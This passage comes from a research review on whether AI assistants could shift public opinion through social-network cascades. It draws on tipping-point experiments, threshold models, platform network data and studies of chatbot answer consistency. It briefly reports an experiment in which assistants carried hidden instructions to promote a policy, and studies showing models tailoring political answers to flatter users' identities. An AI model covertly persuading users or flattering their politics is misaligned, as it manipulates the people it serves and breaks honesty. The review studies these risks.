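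There is also little evidence on repeated exposure. The eight-week experiment's weekly surveys showed no build-up in persuasion, but participants whose assistant had the hidden instructions encountered UBI only about two or three times on average. Participants whose conversations offered more openings for the subject encountered it more often but were no more persuaded. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from people who discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, which may help distinguish lasting change from a brief reaction. Neither study covers years of use, over which an assistant's influence might accumulate or users might learn to discount it.

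The trials also do not follow what participants later tell their friends. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closest, with experiments on 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A shift in someone's opinion is therefore weak evidence that they will act on it, let alone argue for it among friends.

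Whether users reveal their new opinions to their contacts could decide how far those opinions spread. The eight-week experiment's uncertain estimate was a one-point change in support, which would be 10,000 people in a population of a million. In the earlier example of a dense network, that would be enough to convert almost everyone if nobody changed back and their contacts could see what they thought. If half of the 10,000 kept their new opinion to themselves, the other half would convert only a small fraction of the population, and an even smaller fraction if later converts were equally quiet.

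## Experiments on groups: whether a minority can tip a population

Experiments on groups can show what happens after the first people adopt a view, because researchers choose who starts with it and who can influence whom. Most of these experiments have used websites, names or songs instead of contested opinions, and few have included an AI.

### A health forum in two kinds of network

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) was an early test of complex contagion. The 1,528 participants came from health websites, and each had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In half of the 12 networks, a person's buddies were often buddies of one another. In the other half, Centola shuffled the links at random while keeping each person's number of buddies the same. The behaviour was registering for an online health forum that participants could hear about only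 through their buddies. One randomly chosen member of each network sent the first invitations, and each new registration triggered messages to that person's buddies.

Over three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second message than after one, and a third message raised the likelihood further, but by less. People who registered after repeated messages were also more committed to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one message ever returned, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

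The results favour clustering, but they don't fit a strict rule that people adopt only after two of their contacts have. The spread in each network started with one person, so that rule would have stopped it immediately. Many people evidently registered after a single message, as in the models in which people sometimes adopt early. In those models, long ties become more useful as the population grows. Centola's largest networks had only 144 people, so the advantage of clustering may not extend to millions of users.

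Registering took little effort, and Centola expected more demanding behaviours to need more reinforcement. Also, whenever a participant registered, all of their buddies were told, whereas someone who changes their mind after consulting an assistant may tell nobody.

### A committed minority of one quarter

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a minority could overturn a convention a group had already agreed on. The researchers placed 194 people in 10 online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. Both earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

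In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other members were using it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate.

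The researchers explained this with a simple rule, in which people use whichever name would have matched more of their recent partners. Participants' choices fitted a memory of about 12 partners. Let C be the committed share of the group, x the chance that a partner uses the new name, and g(x) the chance that most of a person's last 12 partners did, with a coin flip to settle ties. A very large group then settles where

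x = C + (1 − C) g(x).

If C is 21%, the group settles with about 2% of the other members using the new name at any one time. Once C exceeds about 24%, the equation no longer has a solution with so few converts, and everyone switches.

Members who follow this rule have a threshold of one half, so a minority of 25% would convert nobody if everyone could see the whole group. But each person remembers only 12 partners, and at first about 3% of members happen to have met mostly confederates. These members start using the new name, which makes others more likely to meet it often enough to switch too.

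A minority can tip the group only if it is committed. If the people who started with the new name followed the same rule as everyone else, more than half of the group would have to start with it. Users persuaded by an assistant are unlikely to be as committed as paid confederates. The shifts in the persuasion trials mostly faded, and the hidden campaign that Velez and colleagues tested changed the minds of far fewer than a quarter of users. An assistant that kept renewing its users' opinions might come closer to producing a committed minority.

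Centola and colleagues caution that 25% is not universal. In their model, the required minority grows when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half. The experiment also didn't test the effect of network structure, because any member of a group could meet any other.

### Eight versions of the same music market

An experiment that starts several identical populations can show how much of the outcome is due to chance. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes such an experiment with 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their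 world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among people who chose independently. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. Songs that were most popular among independent listeners rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The ranked list may have strengthened the effects by making other people's choices more noticeable, and also by putting popular songs where people were likely to try them first, even if they didn't care what others thought.

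Participants within each world seemed to agree about which songs were good, and someone who observed only one world could have mistaken this agreement for shared taste. If an assistant had recommended the same song in all eight worlds, the results would probably have differed less between worlds, but popularity would have been no better a guide to quality.

The experiment probably understates social influence, since people took part only once and could not discuss the songs. Nobody had to give up a previous opinion, because all the songs were new to them.

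### When a majority of incentives is not enough

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues studied a change that people had reasons to resist in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. They recruited about 800 strong partisans around the 2020 US presidential election and formed groups of 12, each entirely Republican or entirely Democratic. Participants did not know that their group was all from one party. In random pairs, for up to 45 rounds, they chose between two options, earning 200 points if their choices matched and 50 if they did not.

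Once a group had a clear majority choice, the researchers targeted about half of its members, who could now earn 350 points by choosing the other option, whatever their partner did. The rest still earned points only for matching their partner. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, the team's summary for general readers, reports that 68 groups completed enough of the experiment to count.

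Only the labels on the options varied. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and others between a picture of a triumphant Donald Trump and one of a triumphant Joe Biden.

With the neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the people with new incentives. If exactly half of each group had these incentives, the average result implies that about 85% of members chose the new option. With the political pictures, the corresponding range is 31% to 53%, so there was no evidence of spread beyond the targeted half. Members kept making different choices and losing points as a result.

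Participants who felt more strongly about the two parties or candidates were less likely to switch when the labels were political, but not when the labels were neutral. Average behaviour did not change detectably after the news networks called the election for Biden.

Identity had the opposite effect at the beginning, when groups with political labels agreed on their own candidate much faster than other groups agreed on a symbol. An assistant's answer that fits a political group's identity might likewise spread quickly within the group and stop at its edge.

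### Why a convention tips more easily than a conviction

The incentives in this experiment make it possible to see how a conviction changes a threshold. Let c be what a person gains by matching their partner, and b the value they place on keeping the old option for its own sake. If a share x of possible partners choose the new option, the expected gain from matching them is cx. Staying with the old option is worth c(1 − x) + b. The person therefore switches when

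x > 1/2 + b/(2c).

For a naming convention, b is close to zero and the threshold is one half. In the experiment by Ehret and colleagues, c was 150 points. A partisan who valued their own candidate's picture at 60 points would need 70% of partners to switch first. Someone who valued it at more than 150 points would not switch even if everyone else had.

A few such people can be enough to stop the spread. Each member of a group of 12 has 11 possible partners. If all six targeted players switch, 55% of a non-targeted player's possible partners have switched, which is just enough when b is zero. If one targeted player refuses, the figure falls to 45%. Real players don't calculate this exactly, but some targeted players did refuse when the labels were political.

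For a political opinion, b is likely to be larger than for a convention, since people may hold the opinion because they think it is true or because it expresses who they are. The value of c is often smaller, since people lose less by disagreeing with any one person. Among close friends c can be substantial, but if those friends already share the old opinion, a large c gives people a reason to keep it.

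An assistant could make tipping easier by giving people reasons to think the old view is wrong, which would reduce b. If it convinced them the new view was better, b would become negative and the threshold would fall below one half. Such persuasion seems more likely for an unfamiliar policy than for a choice of party. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a large laboratory test of a related threshold model, in which preferences change gradually while pressure to conform discourages people from switching.

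The source of a new view can also make people more attached to the old one. Ehret and colleagues cite Kenya's Meru District, where a council of local male leaders banned female genital cutting in the 1950s. People apparently saw the council as a tool of the colonial government, and the ban seems to have strengthened support for the practice. Users who think an assistant belongs to the other side might react similarly, although the one experiment on perceived bias described earlier found only weaker persuasion.

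### AI members in human groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models took part as ordinary group members. Groups of 24 worked in random pairs, describing the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. After each round, each partner saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Consensus strength is the average similarity of everyone's final descriptions.

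| AI members | Consensus strength | Who moved more towards the other's way of describing the shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | No clear difference |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | Humans |
| 50% | 0.59 | Humans |
| 75% | 0.73 | Humans |

A few AI members slightly strengthened agreement, more of them disrupted it, and a large majority restored it around the AI members' way of describing the shape. Human groups tended to compare the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by AI listed triangles and squares. People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, except in the group with 75% AI members. Participants in that group were less happy with the final description.

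The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the percentages. The 12.5% condition had only one group of 24, with three AI members, and the other conditions appear to be just as small, so differences between individual groups could explain some of the rises and falls. When the researchers used a weaker model in the 33.3% condition, consensus strength was 0.73 instead of 0.53, so the disruption also depends on the model.

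Unlike a shared assistant, the AI members meet people one at a time and adjust to what they hear. People who picked up an AI's wording could pass it on, but the study did not measure how much of the spread happened this way.

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. In two studies with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, a bot that contributed arguments widened the range of arguments people expressed, even when the researchers labelled it as AI. Everyone in a group could read the bot's messages, so the effect may come from common exposure.

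### Do people pass on what an AI told them?

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a minority can tip a population. Its 1,155 participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept three small losses at the start to reach much larger gains later. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human populations discovered this strategy.

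The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the best strategy. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. People learned the strategy in all 15 populations that began with machines. In nine of these, it lasted until the final generation, having passed from person to person three times.

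Visible scores made it much easier for good strategies to spread. Participants earned more for playing well, and 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer available. In the researchers' simulations, good strategies spread poorly when players could not tell who was successful. Political opinions have no such score. Even with visible scores, six populations lost a strategy that was clearly better, so the experiment does not suggest that whatever an AI teaches people will keep spreading.

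*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of opinions. In the study, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot opposed the participant's view, supported it or gave both sides.

| Chatbot | Participants who changed their stated position after the chatbot | Later replies to the person that expressed agreement |
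|---|---|---|
| Opposed the user | 59% | 31% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Supported the user | 33% | 49% |

A conversation with an AI can therefore affect how someone talks to the next person. In this experiment, however, the next person was a member of the research team following a script that moved from disagreement towards consensus, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have changed a real partner's mind.

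Other studies of mixed chains leave the same gap. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people and AI models shared the stages of producing a text, and each chain in the second study had one person and three AI agents. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), only language models passed the text along, and people judged it at the end. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) notes that researchers know less about the collective outcome of conversations that include AI than about how people judge single pieces of AI-written text.

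No published experiment appears to measure directly whether people persuaded by an AI then change the opinions of others who have not used it. Song and colleagues' design could measure this if the second person were an ordinary participant whose opinion the researchers also measured.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the AI moves the first person by 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the second person moves by a tenth as much. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting the difference reliably would take about 17,000 pairs for each chatbot being compared. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand would reduce this number, but 83 participants would still be far too few.

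### Groups made up only of language models

Experiments on simulated populations are much cheaper. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and had them exchange opinions for 80 rounds. The agents usually converged, and better-connected networks converged faster, as DeGroot's averaging model predicts. But the opinion they settled on depended little on their starting opinions. DeGroot's formula correctly predicted whether the agents would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Discussions of bitcoin tended to end in opposition even if most agents had started in favour, while discussions of veganism tended to end in support.

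Even such agents do not always converge. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) found that separate opinions could survive when most of an agent's contacts shared its view, and that the results differed between the two language models they tested.

This is weak evidence about people. Copies of one model share the same leanings, so their agreement may come largely from common exposure, as in the simulation of lock-in. The agents also have no friendships or reputation to protect, and their instructions affect how far they converge. When Yazici and colleagues stopped telling agents how much weight to give their own opinions, the final disagreement was about twice as large. A useful comparison would have agents reconsider the topic for 80 rounds without seeing one another's answers. If they drifted to the same opinion as the connected agents,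 the network would explain little about where the connected agents ended up.

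## Network and usage data: how real users are connected

The cascade calculations so far have mostly used average degrees between 1 and 15. Many online networks record far more contacts per person, but most of those contacts may not influence any one of that person's opinions. Using the same chatbot does not by itself connect people in a network.

### Friends, contact lists and follows

*The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) gives one of the most complete pictures of a friendship network, but its data are now 15 years old. It covers everyone who was active on Facebook in May 2011 and had at least one friend there. *A Blue Start* (Smith, Amburg and colleagues, 2025) provides newer data, covering almost all the follows on Bluesky, a social media site similar to Twitter. The Skype data in *Local cascades induced global contagion* link two people only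 if both had approved the contact.

| Network | Period | Accounts | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends | May 2011 | 721 million | 190 |
| Skype contacts | 2003 to 2011 | 510 million | 8.6 |
| Bluesky follows | up to October 2025 | 39.7 million | about 60 |

Bluesky follows are one-way, so the Bluesky figure is the number of accounts a person follows. People also differ widely from these averages. The median Facebook user had 99 friends, about half the mean, while a few had reached the site's limit of 5,000.

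If everyone's threshold is 0.18, these averages put Facebook and Bluesky far above the cascade window, whatever the shape of their degree distributions. Watts's cascade condition requires a weighted sum over vulnerable people to exceed the average degree, which is 190 for Facebook and 60 for Bluesky. Only people with up to five contacts are vulnerable, and each has a weight of at most 20 (5 × 4), so the sum can't exceed 20. Skype's average degree is low enough to meet the condition in principle, but its degrees vary so much that the sum is only about 3, which is too small to meet it.

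If friend counts on Facebook follow a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve) with Facebook's median and mean, a single seed could start a global cascade only if one adopter were enough to convert people with up to about 45 friends. That means a threshold of about 0.022. An assistant that supported the new view could lower the effective threshold from 0.18 to that level if it had about 16% of all influence on each user. With 18%, it would convert everyone directly. In a network this dense, the assistant makes a cascade possible without converting everyone itself only within a narrow range of influence.

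Cascades that start from large seeds are also harder to trigger in a network like Facebook's. In the earlier example with an average of eight contacts, a seed of 0.7% of the population led almost everyone to adopt. For the lognormal version of Facebook, the required seed under the same equation is roughly 10%. People with hundreds of friends see a fairly accurate sample of the population, so they don't adopt until the share of adopters in the population is close to their threshold.

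These calculations assume random links, but Facebook friendships are clustered. Ugander and colleagues found that for users with 100 friends, 14% of the pairs among those friends were friends with each other. In a random network of the same size and density, the figure would be less than one in a million. Clustering on Bluesky is also orders of magnitude higher than in an equivalent random network, according to *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025). Facebook also had short paths, averaging 4.7 steps between users, so it was a small-world network.

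The network's local groups were dense enough to provide plenty of reinforcement. A typical user with 100 friends had a core group among them in which everyone knew at least 15 of the others. If people adopt a view after hearing it from two or three friends, however many friends they have, it can easily spread through such a group. If they instead follow a fractional threshold of 0.18, someone with 100 friends adopts the view only after 18 of them have, and the core guarantees only 15 contacts.

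Data from Skype favour models in which people adopt a service once a certain fraction of their contacts have, rather than a certain number. In *Service adoption spreading in online social networks*, Iñiguez, Ruan and colleagues (2017) counted how many of a person's contacts had already paid for a Skype service when that person first paid. The distribution of these counts differed between people with few contacts and people with many, but became nearly the same once the researchers divided each count by the person's number of contacts.

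### Why fewer contacts may count

A link in such data shows only that one user could influence another. Iñiguez and colleagues note that online networks include insignificant ties and leave out some offline ones. A user's view on a pension reform, for example, might depend on a partner, two colleagues and a brother, only some of whom are on the user's friend list. The relevant degree is the number of people whose opinion on that subject the user knows and cares about, and it probably varies by subject.

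A network can return to the cascade window if people discuss a subject with fewer friends, but this depends on how the remaining discussion partners are distributed. If everyone discussed a subject with a random 2% of their Facebook friends, they would have an average of 3.8 partners. In a Poisson network with that average, each link would open about 1.8 further links at a threshold of 0.18, and a single seed could start a global cascade. In the lognormal version of Facebook, each link would open only about 0.7. Someone with 2,000 friends would still have about 40 partners and be hard to convert, while many others would have one partner or none.

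People with many friends probably discuss politics with a smaller fraction of them, because time is limited. This would make discussion circles more similar in size and cascades easier. Lists of online friends are therefore a poor guide to the risk of a cascade. A survey that asked people whom they had talked to about a particular question would be more useful.

### How rare are scale-free networks?

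The threshold models also used scale-free networks, in which the number of contacts follows a power law. Researchers have disputed for years whether real networks have this property. Ugander and colleagues concluded that a strict power law did not fit Facebook, because their plot was clearly curved where a power law would give a straight line.

*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) tested for power laws in 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. For each network, Broido and Clauset found the part of the upper tail that a power law fitted best, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with other distributions on the same data. Only 4% of the networks met their strictest criteria, and 49% showed no evidence of a power law. A lognormal distribution fitted at least as well in 88% of cases. No social network reached either of the two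 strongest categories of evidence, although a power law was at least plausible for 48% of the social networks.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, a reply to an earlier version of that paper, objected that nobody should expect noisy real data to follow an exact power law. Even the standard model in which newcomers prefer to connect to well-connected members does not produce one. They therefore counted a network as scale-free if the far tail of its degree distribution behaves roughly like a power law, and estimated the exponents of 115 networks. By this definition, 49% of the undirected networks were scale-free.

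Voitalov and colleagues show that no statistical test can confirm the looser definition from a finite network, because a distribution can take any form up to an arbitrarily large degree and still meet it. They also accepted exponents of up to 5, a limit they call arbitrary, but the extreme inequality that makes scale-free networks special in theory requires an exponent below 3.

Another reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), examined how the pattern changes with network size and concluded that many networks are inherently scale-free. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things. One side describes networks as they are and the other describes what a network would approach if it kept growing the same way forever, so both could be right about the same network.

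The exponent is also hard to estimate. Tiandong Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 sets of degrees from the collection that Broido and Clauset had used. A common method for choosing where the tail begins can split a group of members who have the same degree. In 9.9% of the fits, the number of those members included determined whether the estimated exponent was above or below 3. For one network of 9,875 co-authors, the estimate was about 4 or about 7, depending on which part of the data the method was allowed to search.

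Whether the number of connections per person follows a power law or a lognormal distribution matters much less for threshold cascades than the intensity of the dispute suggests. The exact number of hubs matters mainly if some people are simple spreaders, who adopt after a single exposure. Under a power law with an exponent of 3 or less, even a tiny share of simple spreaders is enough for a global cascade. A lognormal distribution requires some minimum share, but for the one that fits Skype, this is only a little over 1% when everyone else has a threshold of 0.18. An assistant whose answers won over a few per cent of people after a single exposure would therefore have nearly the same opportunity to set off a global cascade under either distribution.

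### The users of one chatbot

Two people who use the same chatbot are not connected unless they have met some other way. Applying a threshold model therefore means starting with a social network and marking the people in it who use the assistant. These people are a minority in most places. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story.

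The share is higher in rich countries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* surveyed nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Argentina. In the past week, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% a year before (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*).

Not all of these people use the same assistant. In the previous year's survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 34% of respondents had used some AI system in the past week and 22% had used ChatGPT. At least a third of weekly AI users had therefore used only other systems that week. Some of the rest may have used a rival alongside ChatGPT, so probably fewer than two thirds relied on ChatGPT alone.

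The audience for any one answer about public affairs is much smaller. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% called AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that this use was not rising in the UK and the US. News is only part of what can shape a political opinion. About 6% of American conversations in the Claude figures mentioned earlier touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

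| Group | Use chatbots for news each week |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% |
| Youngest age group | 17% |
| Oldest age group | 5% |
| Most intensive news consumers | 18% |
| People who get news once a day | 7% |
| Very left-wing | 16% |
| Very right-wing | 15% |

People who already follow the news closely or hold strong views are the most likely to ask a chatbot about it. They are probably harder to persuade than average, but they may also be more inclined to talk about politics with friends. Many ask the chatbot about a story they have already seen. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a source is reliable.

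The 10% figure puts a rough upper limit on how much support a new view could get from the chatbot users a person knows. At a threshold of 0.18, someone with nine contacts, close to Skype's average, needs two of them to adopt the view before adopting it too. If people who use chatbots for news were scattered at random, that person would have a 23% chance of knowing at least two. Those two contacts would also have to use an assistant that supported the view, accept its answer, and let the person know.

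Some people see AI-written answers without choosing to use a chatbot. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% of respondents in the nine-country survey had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week. Google also places AI-written overviews above many search results, although the Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds them for some queries about breaking news. If such features agree with the same company's chatbot, they could give many non-users the same answers that the chatbot's users get.

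### Private conversations

Because conversations with an assistant are private, a user's contacts see only what the user later says, posts or does. By then the user may have combined the assistant's answer with information from other sources or forgotten where it came from, and many users may say nothing about it.

The effect of this silence depends on how people interpret it. Suppose that only a share v of adopters ever reveal their new view, and that their contacts assume the others still hold the old one. On average, each link that carries the new view then leads to v times as many further links that carry it as it would if every adopter spoke. In a Poisson network with a threshold of 0.18, a single seed could start a global cascade only if v were above 52% at an average of three contacts, and above 75% at an average of five. If fewer than about half of adopters spoke, no average number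 of contacts would allow such a cascade, so the cascade window would disappear.

People may instead ignore contacts whose opinion they don't know. Silent opponents then drop out of the count along with silent supporters. Someone with 20 friends, only four of whom have ever mentioned the subject, needs one adopter among those four instead of four among the 20. Such silence could help a view spread in a dense network, as long as enough people still speak to keep the network connected. The first interpretation seems more likely when one view is the obvious default, and the second when the question is unfamiliar and friends could hold any view.

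A user who shares the assistant's opinion may or may not mention the assistant. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who used AI chatbots trusted the news chatbots provided, compared with 17% of people who did not use them. Mentioning the assistant would therefore make the argument less convincing to many non-users. If users don't mention it, listeners may count several friends who asked the same assistant as independent sources.

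### How things have spread in practice

The Skype study followed purchases of calling credit for 89 months and recorded when each user first paid. The average threshold was 0.19, close to the 0.18 that Watts had chosen for illustration. The study measured a person's threshold by how many contacts had paid by the time that person did, so it overstates the threshold of anyone who had been ready earlier. It also covers only people who eventually paid, and they are likely to have had lower thresholds than those who never did.

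New buyers with no paying contacts kept appearing, at a roughly constant rate after an initial period, so the purchases did not resemble a cascade from a single seed. Each of these buyers set off at most a short chain of purchases by people with one paying contact. People who bought only after several contacts had paid made growth accelerate, and eventually connected the local groups of buyers into one huge cluster. Even so, the service reached less than 6% of active users in seven years.

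The researchers' explanation is that no amount of persuasion from friends would have interested most users in the service. When they compare the earlier model of steady persuasion with the Skype data, they set the share of these immune users at 73%. Under the cascade condition, with the measured degrees and thresholds and nobody immune, each link would open about two further links, so one buyer could have started a global cascade. With 73% immune, each link opens only a little more than half a further link, so outside influences had to keep supplying new buyers.

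If an assistant spread an opinion in the same way, adoption would grow slowly and appear in many small, unconnected groups. The comparison is limited because people pay for calls they want to make, and they can check a phone service in a way that they can't check most political claims.

Studies of online diffusion by Sharad Goel and co-authors suggest that the Skype pattern of short chains is common. They find that most cascades are tiny, and that broadcast, in which one source reaches many people directly, often contributes much to the large ones. If a celebrity's followers each share a post once, it can reach a million people without passing through more than one intermediary. Counting the people who shared it would not distinguish it from a post passed along a long chain of friends.

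The small size of most cascades is consistent with Watts's model. Near the upper edge of the window, his simulations produced hundreds of small cascades for every global one. The importance of broadcast is harder to reconcile with a model in which large cascades grow from person to person, and it suggests that large audiences more often form through common exposure. But data on shared posts could miss long chains of persuasion, because a change of opinion, unlike a shared post, may take several conversations and leave no record.

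### Like linked with like

Friends tend to resemble one another, which sociologists call homophily. Ugander and colleagues found that Facebook users mostly befriended people of a similar age and from the same country, but found no strong preference for the same gender. Users with many friends also tended to be friends with one another.

Homophily by age would concentrate an assistant's influence among young people. Suppose all nine of a person's contacts are in that person's age group. The chance that at least two of them use chatbots for news is 47% in the youngest group and 7% in the oldest. If age made no difference to friendships, both figures would be about 23%. A view that started with an assistant might therefore spread among young people and then stall, because few older people would hear it from more than one contact.

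Homophily by age could also be mistaken for an assistant's influence. If young people favoured a policy for reasons unrelated to AI, a survey would still find more support for it among people whose friends use chatbots, because they and their friends are probably young. Adjusting for age would remove this error, but not errors from unmeasured traits such as curiosity.

The researchers compared purchases in the Skype data with a null model and concluded that influence, not homophily, dominated the spread across the whole network. Iñiguez and colleagues caution that separating the two for individuals remains a challenge. The analysis excluded links between people who first paid at the same time, since neither could have followed the other. But contacts in the same country could still have responded to the same price or advertisement a few weeks apart.

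Friendships that cross age groups would suit the test described earlier, in which a random subset of users receives a changed answer, because few people in the oldest group ask chatbots about the news. If their opinions shifted with the answer given to their younger friends and relatives, common exposure to the assistant would be an unlikely explanation.

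## Records of deployed assistants: whether answers are uniform and users converge

The calculations for a shared assistant were based on the assumption that it gives every user the same answer and never changes it. Tests of current models only partly support this. Models often repeat themselves when people ask the same question, but their position on a political issue often depends on what the user asks them to write.

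### One assistant, several answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions from real conversations and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They measured similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Answers with similar content score close to 1 and unrelated answers close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, even though the settings allowed much random variation.

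Political writing varies more. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested the models behind six chatbots on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. For each proposal, they set 77 tasks, such as writing an essay, a speech or a letter. They adapted the tasks from *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of realistic writing requests. Another model then rated whether each text was for or against the proposal.

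One assistant's answers can vary widely. Among Grok's texts on introducing a third legal gender, 12 were mostly or entirely in favour, 25 neutral, 37 mostly or entirely against, and three refusals. The proposal was the same each time and the settings kept random variation to a minimum, so most of the differences must come from the task.

The table shows, for each model, the number of proposals on which at least half of its texts fell into a single category. The last column shows how closely the model's positions across all proposals matched those of the other five models.

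| Model | Mostly supportive texts | Mostly neutral texts | No clear tendency | Average correlation with the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21 | 31 | 55 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 | 58 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 | 37 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 | 54 | 0.79 |
| GPT | 7 | 77 | 23 | 0.77 |
| Grok | 50 | 9 | 48 | 0.63 |

Some of the support probably comes from the wording of the proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, though these proposals have opposing aims. The models complied with 83% to 93% of requests for a text calling a proposal a good idea, and with at least 97% of requests for one calling it a bad idea. A user who has already chosen a side can therefore expect help in arguing for it, whatever the model's default position. Bruinsma and colleagues had not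 finished checking the ratings against human judgement, so small differences between models may not mean much.

Answers can also vary with the language of the question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which uses politicians' social media posts, also finds that models take inconsistent positions when the prompt changes.

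### Memory, flattery and separate audiences

An assistant that knows something about its users can give them different answers to identical questions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT accounts a user's views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, but not the user's party, and asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for accounts with typically Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often for those with typically Democratic views. This happened both when the researchers entered the views as standing instructions and when ChatGPT had stored them in its memory. The study was small and compared the answers qualitatively, so it shows that tailoring occurs but not how strong it is.

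Demographic details can have a similar effect. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), the Chinese model Qwen-3-Max gave two main kinds of answer to a question about the security of the US-Mexico border. Users whose answer began with enforcement were 39 years old on average, and users whose answer began with geography were 21.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's identity from that of the user's stated opinion. They gave 13 models 450 political dilemmas, with or without a description of the user's political type and with or without a statement of opinion. Some models responded more to the description and others more to the opinion. When both were included, a model's position generally shifted by less than the sum of the two separate effects. Users who avoid political statements may therefore still get different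 answers if the model has information about who they are.

Tailored answers do not necessarily keep users apart. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured each user's initial side but still narrowed the gap between the two sides. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with and without memory over five days, but the trial concerned relationship advice, so it cannot settle whether memory divides people politically.

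In the threshold model, an assistant that gives different users different answers can still help a view spread. Suppose an assistant with a share of influence of 0.10 supports a new view to a random half of the population and opposes it to the other half. Opposition at this share has no effect on cascades from single seeds, so the cascade window widens as much as in the earlier example, where only half the population used a supportive assistant. In practice, the half who hear support would mostly be people who already lean that way, so the view might spread only within their political camp.

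Different groups may also choose different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers. If each company trained its model on its own users' feedback, the models could diverge.

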